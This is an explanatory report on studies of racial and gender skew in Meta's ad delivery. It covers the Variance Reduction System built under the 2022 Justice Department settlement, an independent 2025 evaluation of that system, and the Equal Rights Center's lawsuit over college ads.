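The authors wrote that Meta's platform "racially discriminates" in delivering education ads. The 2019 study had only called skew in job and housing ads "potentially discriminatory". The evidence for skew is good, but calling it discrimination assumes that Meta has no adequate justification for it. The authors acknowledge that familiarity with a college or ties to its alumni could differ by race, and that they could reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by avoiding elite or local colleges. A lawsuit based on the study has since brought the question of legality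 to court.

### The cost of testing from outside

The group's newest audit appears to be *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates VRS itself. All of these audits took money and a good deal of preparation. The job study cost nearly $5,000 in ads and took several months, partly because the researchers had trouble finding employers with similar jobs and published workforce figures. They suggested that platforms give auditors a discount, but recognized that ordinary advertisers might pose as auditors to get it.

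Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, argue that such costs put these methods out of reach for many real advertisers, and that voter records are not widely available. Working with a state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google, they used Google's guesses about users' gender and found that the ads went disproportionately to users labelled male. That was what the agency needed to know, since it wanted to reach men and women equally. But comparing the ads' audience with the state's population cannot show how much of the imbalance came from Google's predictions, the price of reaching women or who was searching.

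## How the findings reached advocates, regulators and courts

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination in March 2019, about a week before the first version of *Discrimination through Optimization* came out. Facebook had said HUD had no evidence that the company's own delivery systems created discrimination, and the study supplied evidence on that question.

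Upturn's November 2018 brief in *Onuoha* also could not have cited the findings, because there were no results yet. Facebook's civil rights audit was under way before the study appeared. *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising*, Facebook's March 2019 announcement, mentions that a civil rights law firm was reviewing the company's ad tools as part of the audit. Imana and colleagues later cited the final audit report, from 2020, along with academic research, as showing a need to change ad delivery. That makes the audit a second source of pressure on Facebook, but it is not evidence that the study influenced the auditors.

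A January 2023 report by Meta itself provides a firmer link. The report, which was about VRS, cited both the audit and the 2019 study, according to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Equal Rights Center, a Washington civil rights group, filed in a later lawsuit. In it, Meta acknowledged outside researchers' concern that its system "may nudge ads to certain groups of people" even when advertisers choose very broad audiences. The citation shows that Meta considered the study relevant to VRS, but a settlement already required the company to build the system, so the citation does not show that the study caused it.

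### The government's case

Facebook chose to have a federal court hear HUD's administrative charge, and HUD passed the case to the Justice Department, as RTTNews reported in *Meta, US Dept. Of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*. The two departments used legal discovery to obtain information about Meta's advertising practices and tested its delivery algorithms themselves, according to the Equal Rights Center. They therefore did not have to rely on outside studies.

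In one test, the government ran 150 housing ads to people who lived near two towns, one 60 percent Black and the other 90 percent white. Although the users had similar incomes, ages and locations, Facebook showed the ads for homes in the mostly white town disproportionately to white users, and the ads for homes in the mostly Black town disproportionately to Black users. The government also found that Facebook was less likely to show white users an ad picturing a Black family than an identical ad picturing a white one. The Economist took similar figures on pictured families from the 2019 preprint, but they are missing from the final paper. The government's result supports the pattern, but the resemblance does not show that its investigators borrowed from the study.

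The Justice Department filed its complaint against Meta and a settlement on June 21, 2022, and the court approved the settlement six days later. It was the department's first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest civil penalty the law allowed (Reuters, 2022). It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. Sapiezynski and colleagues had found in 2019 that this tool still produced audiences heavily skewed by gender, and the government also alleged that the tool's algorithm was discriminatory.

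For a company of Meta's size the penalty was trivial. The more important term was the promise to build VRS.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

VRS compares the people who could see an ad with the people who do. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that this audience received in those 30 days, from any advertiser. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the ad in question. Meta then calculates:

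Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

For gender, the sum covers men and women, and for race, it covers Black, Hispanic, white and all other users. Suppose the eligible ratios are 50 percent men and 50 percent women, but 40 percent of the ad's impressions go to men and 60 percent to women. Each group is off by 0.1, so the sum is 0.2, and half of that is 0.1. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible ratios.

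The baseline is less neutral than it may look. In a hypothetical audience of 100 men and 100 women, each man saw 10 ads last month and each woman saw 30. The eligible ratios are then 25 percent men and 75 percent women, so an ad with three-quarters of its impressions going to women has zero variance, even though the audience is half women.

Once an ad is running, VRS periodically measures the ad's variance and applies a multiplier to the advertiser's bid. In the earlier auction example, a multiplier of two on the trucking ad would bring it level with the nursing ad. A machine learning model determines whether to adjust the bid up or down. It receives only a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, not the user's race or gender.

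Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and ZIP codes to measure variance by race. Imana and colleagues cite a 2021 Meta report for this method. Miranda Bogen, who had co-written the 2019 study while at Upturn, was one of the report's five authors.

The settlement does not require low variance for every ad. It sets coverage targets, which are the minimum percentages of housing ads that must stay within a given variance:

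| Size of ad | Gender within 10% | Race within 10% | Gender within 5% | Race within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 90.2% | 80.1% | 78.3% | 56.8% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 91.7% | 81.0% | 84.5% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm proposed and paid by Meta with the Justice Department's consent, checks Meta's compliance every four months. It recalculates variance and coverage from totals that Meta supplies. It runs no test ads and receives no information about costs, so it can confirm Meta's arithmetic but can do little to check the underlying data. The Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms* lists five Guidehouse reports between June 2023 and October 2024.

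Meta presented VRS as more than a legal obligation. In a statement reposted by TipRanks, Roy Austin Jr., its vice president of civil rights, said the company had worked on the system with the Justice Department for over a year "to help advance the equitable distribution of ads". Meta also chose to extend VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. In its 2023 report, as quoted by the Equal Rights Center, the company accepted that people's preferences and behaviour may reflect past injustice and that personalisation can carry that injustice forward. The 2019 researchers had made a similar point in reply to Facebook's argument about relevance.

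### Testing the remedy

In 2023, AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, called for audits of VRS that were fully independent of Meta. Korolova, Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen and John Heidemann published such an audit in 2025. They examined the terms of the settlement and then bought ads to see what VRS did in practice.

They object first that the terms count impressions instead of the number of people reached. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has zero gender variance. The terms also allow "levelling down", in which a platform makes delivery more equal by showing an ad less to the favoured group without showing it more to anyone else.

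The coverage targets leave a further gap, because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using almost 33,000 US political ads from 2024, which had received 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81 percent target for race lets Meta leave out 19 percent of ads. If those were the ads with the most impressions, 78.9 percent of all impressions in the sample would not be subject to the limit, compared with about 19 percent if the ads were chosen at random.

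All three objections concern what the settlement permits. The researchers had no evidence that Meta was singling out large ads for exemption, and they used political ads as a stand-in for housing ads. The Justice Department agreed to these metrics, so the criticism applies to it as well as to Meta.

The researchers tested Meta's actual system by running each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once without that label. The six ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product rather than housing, because Meta may reject an undeclared housing ad but does not appear to reject a golf ad labelled as housing. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours, to an audience built from lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender. Each ad had three audiences and separate tests for race and gender, making 36 pairs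 in total.

VRS clearly reduced racial variance, which was above 10 percent in all 18 comparisons without it. With VRS, racial variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Gender variance was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 cases without VRS, so there was less to correct.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of their own VRS ads, which gave 42 percent Black users and 58 percent white. Because this target was the ads' own average, the VRS ads were bound to look fairly close to it. The experiment shows that VRS brought very different ads to similar audiences, but it cannot confirm that these audiences matched the baseline Meta is supposed to use.

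Meta's voluntary extension of VRS to job and credit ads looked much weaker. When the researchers declared the hair product ad as housing, about 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, not far below the 60 to 65 percent without VRS. This test used only one ad, but it gave similar results with three audiences. Meta has not committed to specific targets for job and credit ads.

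VRS also made advertising less efficient. Across the 36 pairs, the VRS copy reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02 percent higher. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it, so levelling down did occur. (The authors later corrected an error in the figures for men, which did not change their conclusions.)

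It is less certain that VRS alone caused the extra cost. The two copies ran to separate audiences so that they would not compete with each other, so they may have faced different competitors. Meta also said in its 2023 report that it had changed its delivery algorithms for housing, job and credit ads in other ways, such as by making them ignore protected characteristics that users report. The housing label may therefore have affected more than the bid multiplier.

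The researchers then tried a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the great majority of 36 comparisons with a single VRS campaign, the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost. Landlords could not do this themselves, because Meta's *Special Ad Categories* (2026) bars housing advertisers from choosing an audience by gender. Meta could do it for them, using the same estimates of race that it uses for VRS. The researchers do not offer budget-splitting as a finished solution, and equal budgets would not guarantee equal exposure if one group cost more to reach. But the result undercuts any claim that a more balanced audience has to cost as much as it does under VRS.

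### Upturn's guide for advocates

Upturn's explainer, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, came out in June 2025, the same month as the evaluation. Mitra Ebadolahi of Upturn wrote it with feedback from Korolova and Imana, and the researchers thank her for feedback on their paper. The division of labour was clearer than in the 2019 study, because Upturn contributed the explainer and did not co-author the new research.

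Ebadolahi recast the paper's criticisms as minimum standards for a fair delivery system. Such a system should equalise reach, apply to large campaigns as well as small ones, avoid levelling down, and keep any extra cost to advertisers low and visible. Outsiders should be able to audit it, and it should respond to what users say they want instead of the platform's guesses about relevance. Its goals should not depend on earlier delivery, which would rule out the 30-day baseline in VRS.

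Some of the standards go beyond what the researchers tested. Upturn wants protection extended to ads for education, insurance and health care, and to disability, national origin and combinations of traits. Ebadolahi writes that platforms' tools have repeatedly been found to perpetuate "unlawful discrimination", a firmer statement than Ali and colleagues made in 2019. The guide leaves out the finding most favourable to Meta, that VRS reduced racial variance in every comparison, so an advocate who read only the guide might wrongly conclude that VRS achieved nothing.

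The court's oversight of VRS was due to run through June 27, 2026. It is unclear what happened to the system after that. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records changes to companies' policies, shows that Meta's help page on Special Ad Categories was still in place on August 30. Advertisers switch on VRS by choosing one of these categories, but the categories date from 2019 and also trigger limits on targeting, so Meta could keep them without VRS. Meta's developer guide, updated in May 2026, details the targeting limits but does not mention VRS.

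### *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*

VRS does not apply to education ads. On February 11, 2025, the Equal Rights Center sued Meta in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, alleging that the company steered ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users.

The case rests mainly on the 2024 study by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, whose three sets of experiments the Equal Rights Center describes at length. The center uses the 2019 study as background, along with the 2021 job study and work by ProPublica, Carnegie Mellon University and a later Northeastern team. In places the center is more confident than the researchers. It asserts that choices by Meta's algorithms produced the racial differences, although the researchers had acknowledged that familiarity with a college might differ by race. It also reports no gender difference on LinkedIn, where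 the 2021 study had found one significant result in nine.

The D.C. Human Rights Act bars businesses that serve the public from denying anyone equal enjoyment of their services because of race. The Equal Rights Center argues that Facebook and Instagram are such businesses and that personalised ads are part of their service. It says that violating this law in dealings with consumers also violates the city's consumer protection law. It also claims that Meta deceives users by telling them they see the ads most relevant to them, when it chooses ads partly by race.

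Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), dated July 24, Judge Yvonne Williams rejected each of its arguments:

- Meta said that the group had not identified consumers it could represent. Williams held that Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District were a sufficient class.
- Meta said that a narrower provision, on advertisements that signal a refusal of service, should govern the case. Williams replied that the complaint was about steering ads, and that nobody alleged such a signal.
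- Meta said that the group had shown neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified disparate impact. Williams found that it had linked a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, to a racial disparity, which was enough at this stage.
- Meta said that the group had not identified any misleading statements. Williams listed several from the complaint.

Meta's remaining defence was Section 230. Williams held that it protects a platform only from harms that originate in particular content supplied by others. The group alleged harm from Meta's steering of the college ads, not from their content. Meta would have had nothing to steer without those ads, but that was not enough to earn it Section 230's protection. Upturn had made much the same argument in its 2018 brief, but Williams based her reasoning on a 2024 ruling by another judge of the same court and on federal appeals decisions.

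Williams did not test any of the research in her order, because at this stage a judge has to take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. Meta had pointed out that the group did not say in its complaint how many Black users in the District, if any, had received such ads. She treated that as a matter for later, since it did not affect the group's right to sue. She also did not decide whether Meta could justify a disparity. Her reading of Section 230 is that of a trial court, and she noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had ruled on the point.

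David Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, thinks it could become a model for lawsuits in other states. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case …*, Brody (2025) reports Meta's position that it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that any discrepancies will even out at scale. He answers with *Henderson v. United States*, a 1950 case about segregated railway dining cars, in which the Supreme Court held that low average demand from Black passengers did not justify turning away an individual Black passenger. If courts accepted the comparison, Meta could not defend a skew by proving its predictions were accurate. But the comparison is inexact, because the passenger had asked for a meal, while a Facebook user who never sees a college's ad has not asked for it and can still find the college elsewhere.

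Williams ordered Meta to answer the complaint by August 14, 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, as ongoing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing the plaintiff, has a campaign page, *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*, where it asks people with information about algorithmic discrimination or for-profit universities to come forward.
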